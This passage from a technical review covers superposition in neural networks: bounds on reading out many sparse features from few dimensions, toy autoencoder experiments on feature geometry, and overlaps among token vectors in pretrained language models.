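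(k² / log k) · log(m/k).

The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors. If k, the number of simultaneously active features, is fixed, the total number of features can grow exponentially with d, as the superposition hypothesis requires. Increasing k takes many more dimensions than increasing the total does. Doubling k roughly quadruples the number of dimensions a linear readout needs, whereas it roughly doubles the number basis pursuit needs.

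The upper bound comes from a random code in which each feature direction serves as its own readout. If every entry is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, the probability that two given directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Adding up this probability over all pairs shows that every overlap stays below μ, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

If at most k features are active, their interference is then below kμ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps it below ε. For m = 65,536, k = 64, ε = 1/2 and a 99% chance of success, the formula requires about 880,000 dimensions. With d = 4,096, it covers at most 4 active features.

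The lower bound shows that no code can do much better, even if its readouts differ from the feature directions. The proof uses the m × m matrix BᵀA, where the columns of B are the readouts. The entry in row i and column j is ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, the amount that feature j at strength 1 adds to the reading of feature i. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, because each feature has to be readable when it is active alone.

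An off-diagonal entry counts as large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. If some row had 2k large entries, at least k of them would have the same sign. An input with exactly k of those same-sign features active would then shift the reading of an absent feature by more than ε. So every row must have fewer than 2k large entries.

But when d is too small, some row of the table must contain large off-diagonal entries. The table has rank at most d, since it is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows. The identity matrix, which would mean no interference, has full rank. A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 limits how far small off-diagonal errors can reduce this rank. It shows that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η in absolute value has rank at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)). With η = ε/k, this is of order k² log n / log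 k. If d is smaller, every group of n features contains a pair whose entry is at least ε/k in absolute value. Garg and colleagues apply this to all groups of m/(4k + 1) features.

The strongly interfering pairs can be represented as a graph with a point for each feature and a line between two points if either feature interferes strongly with the other. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line, and Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in such a graph. That minimum implies an average of at least 2k large entries per row, so some row has at least 2k of them, which contradicts the accuracy requirement.

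The lower bound assumes that ε exceeds √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which for m = 65,536 and ε = 1/2 holds only up to k = 14. The bound also contains an unspecified constant. It therefore describes how the number of dimensions needed for linear readout grows, but one cannot use it to calculate the capacity of a particular model.

### Biases and activation functions

A network may not need to recover exact feature values, because real neurons have a bias and an activation function, and many features are either present or absent. Garg and colleagues prove that neither fact changes the growth rate in the worst case. Suppose z contains only zeros and ones, and the reading of feature i must exceed a threshold tᵢ when the feature is present but not when it is absent. If each readout is rescaled so that its own feature contributes 1, the threshold must be below 1 for the feature to be detected when it is alone.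 If feature i is absent and k active features each add more than 1/k to its reading, they push it above 1 and cause a false detection. The argument with Alon's and Turán's theorems then applies as before.

A bias shifts all readings of a feature by the same amount, and an increasing activation function preserves their order. If a neuron with both separates the inputs that contain the feature from those that do not, a threshold on the inner product alone separates them too. A ReLU can remove small errors, as it does for an antipodal pair when only one of the two features is active, but it cannot correct the order of readings once interference has changed it.

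Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a decoder of this kind, ReLU(AᵀAz + b), which uses the feature directions as readouts and adds a bias. For binary features and worst-case inputs, they guarantee that it identifies the k active features for k up to order √(d/log m) with a Gaussian random dictionary, and up to order √d with an equiangular tight frame. The bound for the tight frame has no log m factor, but such a frame can have at most d(d + 1)/2 atoms, so it cannot represent exponentially many features.

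For binary features, the calculation that justified orthogonal matching pursuit also shows that a single threshold separates active from absent features if the number of active features, k, is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2. In this case, μ alone gives no reason to prefer a search to a threshold. The advantage of searching comes from properties such as restricted isometry, which μ does not capture.

### Which directions must be nearly perpendicular

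The lower bound concerns overlaps between readouts and feature directions, and it leaves the overlaps among the feature directions themselves open. To put numbers on the example of "cat" and "happy" that Garg and colleagues use, let the feature direction for "cat" be (1, 0) and the one for "happy" (0.8, 0.6), so that the two overlap by 0.8. Choose the readouts

b_cat = (1, −4/3) and b_happy = (0, 5/3).

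Each readout has an inner product of 1 with its own feature direction and 0 with the other. A text with both features at strength 1 has activations (1.8, 0.6), and both readings are exactly 1.

This example has as many dimensions as features, where a suitable matrix inverse always gives perfect readouts. The surprising part of their result is that something similar works with far more features than dimensions. Start with an incoherent set of unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two further vectors a* and b* that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Then define

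aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

All feature directions now share a large component along a*, and all readouts share one along b*. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and so do any two readouts, while a feature's own direction and readout have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The readings nevertheless remain accurate, because

⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩ + λ⟨cᵢ, a*⟩ + λ⟨b*, cⱼ⟩ + λ²⟨b*, a*⟩,

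and every term on the right is small when i and j differ. In absolute value, the sum is at most (1 + λ)²μ, or 16μ for λ = 3. Giving a* and b* a dimension each, outside the space of the cᵢ, would remove the last three terms altogether. Two extra dimensions are thus enough to turn an incoherent dictionary into one with μ close to 0.9 without changing a single reading.

This construction needs long vectors. For λ = 3, each feature direction and each readout has length √10, or about 3.2, although their inner product is only about 1. If no vector is longer than γ, Garg and colleagues show that the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its readout is at least (1 − ε)/γ². They also give an upper limit on the cosine similarity between the directions of different features:

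εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴).

As ε approaches 0 with γ = 1, each readout approaches its feature direction and different features become perpendicular. The upper limit on overlap rises quickly as ε and γ increase. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.15 for γ = 1 and about 0.59 for γ = 1.1. Vectors only 10% longer than 1 can therefore overlap considerably, although the actual overlap may be smaller than the limit.

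Random noise in the activations changes a reading in proportion to the readout's length, so b_cat in the example picks up 1.67 times as much noise as a readout of length one. Training that requires the network to tolerate noise, or that penalises large weights, therefore somewhat favours short readouts aligned with their features. This could plausibly lead to incoherent feature directions, but linear accessibility alone requires neither noise tolerance nor small weights.

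The result also affects what we can learn from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers have disagreed about whether its decoder columns or its encoder rows are the features' "true" directions. Garg and colleagues answer that each feature has two directions, one used to represent it and one used to read it. Overlaps among decoder columns describe the dictionary's geometry, but interference depends on the products of encoder rows with decoder columns. A code could therefore have a highly coherent decoder and little interference, especially if the decoder columns share one large component, as in the construction with a*.

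### Worst-case and typical interference

On most inputs, interference is far below the worst-case bound kμ, because typical overlaps are small and their contributions partly cancel. For example, suppose a random code has d = 4,096 dimensions and m = 65,536 features, k = 64 features are active at strength 1, and each feature is read out along its own direction. A typical overlap is then 1/64, and the typical interference on one reading is √(k/d) = 0.125. The table compares this case with less favourable ones.

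| Active features | Interference on one reading |
|---|---|
| 64 chosen at random | typically 0.125 |
| 64 that each overlap the readout by +1/64 | 1 |
| The 64 with the largest positive overlaps | about 3.4 |
| Upper bound kμ, with μ about 0.097 | about 6.2 |

The feature is readable only in the first case. In the second, the overlaps are no larger than usual, but they all have the same sign, so an absent feature reads as strongly as a present one. Small overlaps can therefore still add up to a large error when features that regularly occur together shift the reading in the same direction.

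Interference on a single reading is typically 0.125, but the code has 65,536 readings, so the largest reading of an absent feature is usually a little above 0.5. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a Gaussian estimate gives about two false detections per input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the expected number of errors, counting both false detections and missed features, to about 0.1. A weak feature, such as one active at strength 0.5, is hard to distinguish from the strongest interference even if its own reading is accurate.

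A better designed code than the random one would hardly reduce the typical interference. When the active features are chosen at random, the square of the typical interference is about k times the mean squared overlap, and the lowest possible mean squared overlap at these sizes is only 6% below the random value. The typical interference could therefore fall from 0.125 to 0.121 at best. A small μ helps with exceptional inputs. With μ = 1/64, a threshold is certain to separate active from inactive binary features when up to 32 are active, instead of five. If inputs resemble random combinations of features and occasional errors do little harm, there is little benefit in training features to be more incoherent than random vectors.

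Separate readouts do not necessarily avoid this floor. Shi and colleagues compare the average squared error of the best linear readouts with that of the feature directions themselves, for a tight frame and uncorrelated features of equal variance. The best readouts reduce the error by a factor of m/d, here 16, but they are the original feature directions made 16 times shorter. This shrinks both the interference and the contribution of the active feature, which now reads 1/16 instead of 1. The average error falls because most features are absent, so a reading near zero is usually right, but active and absent features remain exactly as hard to tell apart.

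### Guarantees for most inputs

Results from 2026 make the typical case precise. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes a set of k active features, draws all m feature directions at random from the unit sphere, and uses them as readouts. Without other noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

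d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The proof shows that the interference on any one reading has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance k/d, then sums the failure probabilities over all m readings. The required dimension grows with k instead of k². For the earlier example with k = 64, ε = 1/2 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 8,400 dimensions, roughly a hundredth of what the random construction needs to cover every input. With d = 4,096, the formula covers k = 31.

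Most large errors occur on absent features, because there are m − k of them and only k active ones. The interference on each feature is similar, since an absent feature receives it from all k active features and an active one from the other k − 1. If the activations also contain independent noise, Vompa reserves part of the tolerance ε for it, which limits the noise per coordinate to at most order 1/√(log m). In simulations with up to 512 dimensions, 4,096 features and 24 active at once, a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate came close to the measured rate as failures became rare. The simulations could test this only down to a failure rate of 0.25%.

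The guarantee holds for a fixed set of active features and a random dictionary, whereas a trained network has one dictionary and many inputs. If the inputs are independent of the dictionary, averaging over the sets of active features extends the guarantee to most sets for most dictionaries. For example, if the failure probability is at most 0.0001 for every set, then at least 99% of dictionaries fail on at most 1% of the sets. Each dictionary may still fail badly on some sets.

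Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate where reading by thresholds begins to work. For binary features, a Gaussian random dictionary and random sets of k active features, a common threshold reads all features correctly, with probability approaching 1, once d exceeds

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

Below this value, it fails with probability approaching 1. The two square roots come from the most extreme interference among the k active and the m − k absent features. For k = 64 and m = 65,536, the formula gives about 3,700 dimensions, just under 4,096. The formula is asymptotic, so this figure is approximate, but it agrees with the low error rate at a threshold of 0.6.

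On such inputs, optimisation has a smaller advantage than the worst-case theorems suggest. The Lasso, a relative of basis pursuit, needs about 2k ln(m − k) dimensions to find the active features, or 1,400 in this example. The number needed for thresholding approaches the same value when ln k is much smaller than ln m. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that their ReLU decoder handles random sets of up to order d/log m active features when the dictionary is nearly tight and has low coherence. The gap between k and k² scaling therefore comes mainly from requiring that a linear readout never fail.

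A layer usually has to do more than copy single features. It may need to detect that two features are active together, for example "the text is French" and "the text is a question". Li and colleagues show that testing all pairs directly, with one threshold on the sum of two readings, requires

k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

dimensions, about 11,400 in the example. The threshold has to separate the two weakest active readings from the strongest active reading combined with the strongest absent one. In simulations of this task with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, a well-chosen threshold classified every pair correctly in 3,984 of 4,096 random draws. A threshold halfway between the ideal scores did so in two. A bias that leaves the growth rate unchanged can therefore decide whether a code of a given size works.

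Several layers might also carry out a search that one layer cannot. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open problem. They also point out that a layer with d neurons has only d readouts, so it cannot extract each of exponentially many features separately. Vompa compared single-step and iterative sparse autoencoders on activations of the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing the activations with a single-step autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. An autoencoder that selects atoms one after another, as matching pursuit does, raised it by 0.041, but another iterative method raised it by 0.132 after 16 steps. Some searches evidently find better codes than a single linear readout, but this does not show that the model's own layers perform such a search, or that they use features a linear readout would miss.

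All these guarantees for typical inputs assume that the active features are chosen independently of their directions. Li and colleagues show that if an adversary who knows the dictionary chooses the active features, the interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k, and the dimension needed to test pairs of features with a threshold halfway between the ideal scores returns to order k² log m. Even without an adversary, the features active in ordinary text are not independent of the directions, because a network learns the directions from the same kind of text in which the features occur together. Training can arrange the directions of features that often occur together so that their interference cancels or adds up, and results for random dictionaries don't indicate which will happen.

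## Small networks trained on known features

Researchers who use artificial data can see directly which arrangement of features training produces. They choose the features, so they know how many there are and how often each is active, and they can read the feature directions off the trained weights.

### The ReLU autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues built the best-known network of this kind. Its input is a list z of m feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A d × m matrix A compresses the list into d activations, with d smaller than m, and a second step estimates the original values:

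h = Az, ẑ = ReLU(Aᵀh + b).

The columns of A are both the feature directions and the readout directions. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i. The loss has no separate term for overlap, so any incoherence has to come from the reconstruction task.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was active 20% of the time, the four most important formed two antipodal pairs, in which one direction is exactly the negative of the other. At 10%, the network represented all five features, and their directions formed a pentagon. A network without the ReLU represented only the two most important features at every level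 of sparsity. Larger networks, with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions, followed a similar progression, and the less important features began to share dimensions first.

The loss explains why the ReLU matters so much. Without it, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls when the network represents more features, and the second is the cost of interference. For two equally important features in one dimension, leaving one out costs 1, and no way of sharing the dimension costs less. With a ReLU, and a single feature active at strength 1, the interference term becomes

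Σ Iⱼ ReLU(⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)².

Negative overlaps now add nothing to the loss, and with a negative bias, neither do small positive overlaps. Placing the two features at 1 and −1 reduces the loss to zero. Training on sparse inputs therefore penalises positive overlap far more than negative, whereas μ weights the two equally.

### Two features in one dimension

A ReLU can read an antipodal pair well although μ = 1, and a short calculation shows how well. If two independent features are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), the activation is h = z₁ − z₂, and the readings are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). They fail only when both features are present, since h is then 0 and each reading is wrong by 1. The mean squared error of each reading is therefore p². Since each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), Shi and colleagues obtain

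R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

for the share of the variance that the reading explains. It is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear reading stays at 1/2 because each feature contributes half of the variance of h.

Storing one feature perfectly and guessing the average value of the other gives a total error of p(1 − p). The antipodal pair has a total error of 2p², which is lower when p is below 1/3.

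In one dimension, any two unit vectors have μ = 1, so a network cannot store two features incoherently. With four features in two dimensions, the smallest possible μ is cos 45°, or 0.707, which requires four lines spaced 45° apart. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs have μ = 1 but represent very sparse features better. With these pairs, if only one feature is active, at strength 1, the readings of the other three are −1, 0 and 0, and a ReLU recovers the input exactly. Any arrangement with μ = 0.707 contains at least one pair with an overlap of +0.707, so an active feature can give an inactive one a reading of 0.707. A bias could suppress that reading, but it would also lower the readings of active features.

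Two features can also have an overlap of +1, as in a calculation by Tom McGrath that Shi and colleagues report for two features in one dimension without a bias. If both features are important and often active, their weights can both end up near 1/√2. Each reading is then the average of the two values, and no decoder can separate the features. Neither μ nor the mean squared overlap distinguishes this failure from an antipodal pair, because both measures ignore the sign of the overlap.

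### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To find out which arrangements appear when all features are equally important and equally frequent, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They defined the dimensionality of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies, as

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨âᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. For unit vectors, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all others has D = 1.

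In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72°, with an overlap of 0.309, and two more distant directions at 144°, with an overlap of −0.809. Its dimensionality is therefore

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1/2.5 = 2/5,

and five such features together use up exactly two dimensions. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

| Arrangement | Overlaps | μ | Smallest possible μ | Dimensionality |
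|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair (2 features in 1 dimension) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two antipodal pairs (4 in 2) | 0, −1 | 1 | 0.707 | 1/2 |
| Triangle (3 in 2) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron (4 in 3) | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon (5 in 2) | 0.309, −0.809 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 2/5 |

In the trained networks, the dimensionalities clustered at these fractions and at 3/8, the value for eight features in three dimensions. Many of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere.

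All the arrangements in the table are tight frames, so each has the smallest possible mean squared overlap for its size. Their maximum overlap, μ, still ranges from 0.333 to 1, so a low mean does not guarantee a low maximum in these networks. Two antipodal pairs have the same squared overlaps as two perpendicular vectors that are each listed twice, but the features can be read out only from the antipodal pairs.

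In a network with 30 dimensions, features usually form many small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. For example, when five features share three dimensions, three of them form a triangle in a plane and get 2/3 of a dimension each. The other two form an antipodal pair along the remaining axis and get 1/2 each, instead of all five getting 3/5. Most pairs of features therefore don't overlap and a few overlap strongly, whereas in the usual picture of superposition every feature overlaps slightly with many others.

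Antipodal pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity, probably because they fit the most features without positive interference. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid any positive overlap, and only d perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that limit. Storing more features causes some positive interference, as in the pentagon, where a single active feature at strength 1 gives each neighbour a reading of 0.309. A bias of −0.309 would remove these false readings but also lower the active feature's own reading to 0.691. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and made the directions longer to compensate.

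The shapes also depend on the features being alike. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon whose features were each active 5% of the time and made one of them rarer. Its neighbours moved towards it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs that left it out. Gradient descent often failed to make such switches, so they trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. A single run can therefore end in a worse solution than the published shapes. They suspect that the geometry is partly specific to their model.

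### When sharing a dimension lowers the loss

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, chose a task for which the best allocation of dimensions can be calculated exactly. They use the same measure as Elhage and colleagues but call it capacity, and they prove that the capacities of all features add up to at most d. Their network predicts a single number, y = Σ vᵢzᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has only d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss with the best bias is

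(κ − 1) Σ (‖aᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩².

Here κ is the fourth moment, the mean of zᵢ⁴. With variance 1, it equals the kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for variables that are usually close to zero but occasionally far from it.

When a network has a single neuron for two features with v = 1, representing one feature and ignoring the other gives a loss of κ − 1. If the features share the neuron equally, the best squared length for each is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing is therefore better exactly when κ is greater than 3. At κ = 36, for example, it lowers the loss from 35 to about 3.8.

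The same threshold holds for any number of features. If κ is at most 3, the best solution gives the d most important features a dimension each and drops the others. If κ is above 3, a feature gets part of a dimension when its importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ depends on how scarce dimensions are. Features above this range get a full dimension, and those below it get none.

Sparsity raises a feature's kurtosis, κ. If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, then κ = 9/(5p), and sharing dimensions can be beneficial when the feature is active less than 60% of the time. At p = 0.05, κ is 36, and features whose importance differs by a factor of up to 17.5 can share dimensions.

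In the best solutions of this model, all features that share dimensions form one large group rather than small shapes, and each feature overlaps with many others. The loss depends only on each feature's length and capacity, so arrangements with the same lengths and capacities have the same loss, however much their μ differs. The sign of an overlap does not affect the loss either, because the network outputs only a total and does not need to distinguish individual features.

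### Large networks with many equal features

The small shapes in ReLU autoencoders also disappear as the networks grow. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained versions with up to 8,192 equally important features and allowed the readout directions to differ from the feature directions. In larger networks, the diagonal entries of the m × m table of inner products between readout and feature directions became nearly equal, and so did the biases, which were negative. In one network with 512 features, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01.

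The off-diagonal entries looked like noise of the same strength in every row. Cowsik and colleagues also calculated a statistic that approaches zero when no small group of entries dominates a row. The statistic would be 1 for an antipodal pair, but it fell towards zero in the large networks, which rules out a code made of such pairs. The shapes that Elhage and colleagues found may therefore be typical only of small networks.

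When many small contributions add up, the interference on each reading is nearly Gaussian. The individual overlaps then stop mattering, and one number, the standard deviation σ of the interference, describes their whole effect. With each reading scaled so that its own feature contributes 1, Cowsik and colleagues prove that

σ² ≥ ((4p − 3p²)/12) · (m/d − 1).

The first factor is the variance of a single feature value. The second is the smallest possible value of the sum of squared overlaps, averaged over features, so the formula comes from a version of the argument behind the Welch bound. Equality holds only if the feature directions form a tight frame and are also used as the readouts. With p = 0.01 and ten features per dimension, σ is at least 0.17, while an active feature has an average value of 0.5.

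To test whether trained networks reach this limit, Cowsik and colleagues built a tight frame by hand, keeping d of the m rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of ±1 entries with perpendicular rows. Its table of overlaps has a regular pattern that resembles a Persian rug, whereas the trained tables look random. After they tuned one common scale and one common bias, the handmade network had essentially the same loss as the trained ones. Training had thus found a code about as good as a tight frame, but reaching that loss did not require minimising μ as well.

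The bias removes most of the interference on absent features, but each active feature keeps a squared error of about σ², which is roughly pm/(3d) when m is much larger than d. A fraction p of the features is active, so the loss per feature is of order p²m/d, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as p is much smaller than d/m. Cowsik and colleagues show that no other function applied separately to each reading can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Basis pursuit can recover suitable sparse codes exactly, so part of the error comes from the simple decoder and not from the compression.

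### Shared neurons despite spare dimensions

In all these networks, features share dimensions because there are fewer dimensions than features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that features can also share a neuron by chance, which the paper calls incidental polysemanticity. Lecomte and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features and penalized the absolute size of the activations.

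Each feature starts with small random weights to all neurons. Reconstruction makes these weights grow in proportion to their size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish until each feature has only one neuron, usually the one where its initial weight was largest. Two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/d. If those two weights have the same sign, interference pushes the features apart. If they have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the ReLU keeps the readings separate and both features stay. There are about m²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about m²/(4d).

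For 256 features, this formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and still four in a layer of 4,096. Experimental results over this range matched it closely. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect to the penalty.

The two features on a shared neuron have opposite directions, so μ = 1 even though the network had room to make all its features perpendicular. A large overlap in a trained network therefore does not prove that the network was short of dimensions. The result depends on the training data, in which only one feature was active at a time. If "dog" and "aeroplane" occasionally appeared in the same input, their shared neuron would cause errors, and separating them would reduce the loss. Most unrelated features rarely occur together, but nobody has measured how often they would have to before the shared neurons disappeared.

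### How the loss function changes interference

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the largest controlled comparison. They trained 400 small networks, each with 50, 100, 200 or 400 hidden neurons and two or four times as many features. They also varied how often features were active and repeated each setting with 10 or 20 random seeds. They trained one group of networks to minimise the squared error and another to minimise the fourth power of the error, and used untrained random codes as a baseline.

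To measure interference, Borobia and colleagues gave each feature the best possible linear readout, scaled so that the feature itself contributed 1 to its reading. They then divided the mean squared interference by the floor, its smallest possible value, which is the square of the Welch bound. With twice as many features as neurons, they found:

| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random code |
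|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.56 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 24.98 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 29.87 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 32.31 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

The high values for squared error come mainly from differences in the lengths of the feature directions. If a feature's direction is only a fifth as long as the others, its readout has to be five times as strong, and the squared interference on it grows by a factor of 25. A few features with short directions can therefore dominate the average, even if the angles between directions are unremarkable. The high values are evidence of bad interference, but not of a large μ.

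The fourth power probably prevents this neglect because it penalises large errors more heavily. One error of 1 counts as much as 100 errors of 0.1 under the squared loss, but as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. But squared error does not lead to this neglect in every network. The autoencoders in *The Persian Rug* also minimised it, and their feature directions came close to a tight frame. They apply the ReLU after the readout, whereas the networks of Borobia and colleagues apply it to the hidden neurons before the readout. The effect of the loss evidently depends on the architecture.

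The untrained codes are nearly as close to the floor as the best trained ones, so a value near 1 is not evidence of learning. This is partly because of the choice of readout. A random code that used its own feature directions as readouts would have a mean squared interference about twice the floor at these sizes, and the best readouts remove almost all of that excess.

A worst-case measure separates the codes better. For each network, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active before at least one feature's presence can no longer be read by any linear rule with a threshold. With 400 neurons, the limit was 10.5 for networks trained on the fourth power, 8.9 for random codes and 1.07 for networks trained on squared error. The fourth-power networks therefore guarantee a correct reading with up to ten active features, and random codes with up to eight. Their advantage over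 random codes shrank from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400, possibly because every network trained for 50,000 steps and the larger ones needed more.

Another experiment fixed a random code and trained only the readouts. At 100 neurons, the limit was 4.1, compared with 4.4 for untrained networks and 6.0 for fully trained ones, so the improvement came from moving the feature directions. The readouts trained on the fixed code had almost twice the smallest possible interference, but their loss on the training task was 4.7 times lower than that of the readouts with the least interference. Minimizing interference therefore does not always give the best performance, even for a linear readout.

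### From small networks to pretrained ones

These experiments show that ordinary gradient training can produce a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, with the features still readable. They also show that the resulting overlaps depend on the activation function, the loss and the size of the network, so features with identical statistics can form antipodal pairs, a tight frame with noise-like overlaps, or a code in which some features are barely represented.

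A pretrained transformer differs from the small networks in most of these details. It learns to predict text instead of copying a list of features, and many layers read the same residual stream in different ways. Antipodal pairs work well when a neuron with a ReLU reads the activations, but not when the readout is purely linear. Real features also differ widely in frequency, and many are correlated, which changes how features are arranged even in small networks.

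The networks with the clearest shapes had 30 dimensions or fewer, while a language model has thousands. If the trend in *The Persian Rug* continues, a large model should have many small overlaps rather than a few extreme ones, at least among unrelated features. Some predictions about scale can be compared with real models. One geometric argument implies that the loss falls in proportion to 1/d, and Shi and colleagues report that fits to language models support such a connection but do not yet establish its cause.

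Testing the geometry itself is harder without a complete list of a language model's features. One can at least start with vectors whose meaning is already known, such as the vector the model stores for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

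## Token vectors and named concepts in pretrained transformers

A language model ends in an output head, a matrix with one vector for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Each token's score is the inner product of its vector with the final activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each vector is therefore the readout direction of a feature with an obvious name, such as "the next token is 'cat'". A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the activations have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the head is an overcomplete dictionary. The overlaps between its vectors can be calculated directly from the weights.

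### Token overlaps and model width

The prediction loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute part of this pattern to overlaps between feature directions. They used the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues but gave the features unequal frequencies, and they changed the weight decay to control how many features the network represented. With ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, the network had about as many feature directions as dimensions. With a modified version that moves the length of each direction towards 1, it represented all the features.

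When the network represented only some features, the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When it represented all of them, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, the fitted exponents of 1/d were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequencies.

The squared error from interference grows with the squared overlaps. If typical overlaps stay near the Welch bound, which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d, their squares shrink as 1/d, and so does the loss. This argument fails when a few features are much more common than the rest, because the network then gives them extra room and the loss falls faster.

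Liu and colleagues also checked how the trained directions were arranged. About d²/2 directions, belonging to the most frequent features, were longer than 1. This is close to the largest number of vectors that an equiangular tight frame can have. Their mean squared overlap matched the square of the Welch bound, but random vectors would nearly match it too. The variance of the absolute overlaps is more informative, because it is zero in an equiangular frame. In most networks this variance was much smaller than among random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies, so training had moved these directions towards an equiangular arrangement.

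The feature vectors shorter than 1 overlapped more than random vectors do, and in some networks their mean squared overlap was close to 1, so the dictionary as a whole was not always incoherent. In a follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found that the network passes continuously from representing some features to representing all of them as its width d grows. The width at which this happens is proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. A theory that approximates the feature directions by a partial random projection predicts this width, so the transition does not require finely optimised geometry.

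To compare the autoencoder with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature. They took the output heads of four model families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and four sizes of GPT-2. They scaled every token vector to length one and averaged the squared overlaps over all pairs. The averages fell roughly as 1/d, but the data were so noisy that they did not fit a line. What they fitted was the prediction loss on four collections of text:

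L = C/d^α + L₀,

where C and α are the same for all models and L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The result, α = 0.91 ± 0.04, describes how the loss depends on width. It is close to the predicted value of 1, though slightly below it, and is not a measurement of overlaps.

A calculation connects the two quantities. Suppose the final activations have length one and point exactly along wᵢ, the vector of the correct token. The loss is then

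ln(1 + Σ exp(xⱼ − ‖wᵢ‖)), with xⱼ = ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩/‖wᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over all other tokens. For small xⱼ, exp(xⱼ) is approximately 1 + xⱼ + xⱼ²/2. The linear terms would cancel if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions. In real text, "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which draws their vectors together, and Liu and colleagues assume that this leaves a small positive constant that does not depend on width. The squared terms then account for the dependence on width and shrink as 1/d.

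Treating tokens as features is a large simplification. It counts "dog" and "Dog" as separate features and omits anything the model represents without a dedicated token, such as "the text is French". The calculation also assumes that a token's readout points in the same direction as the activations that predict it, which need not be true.

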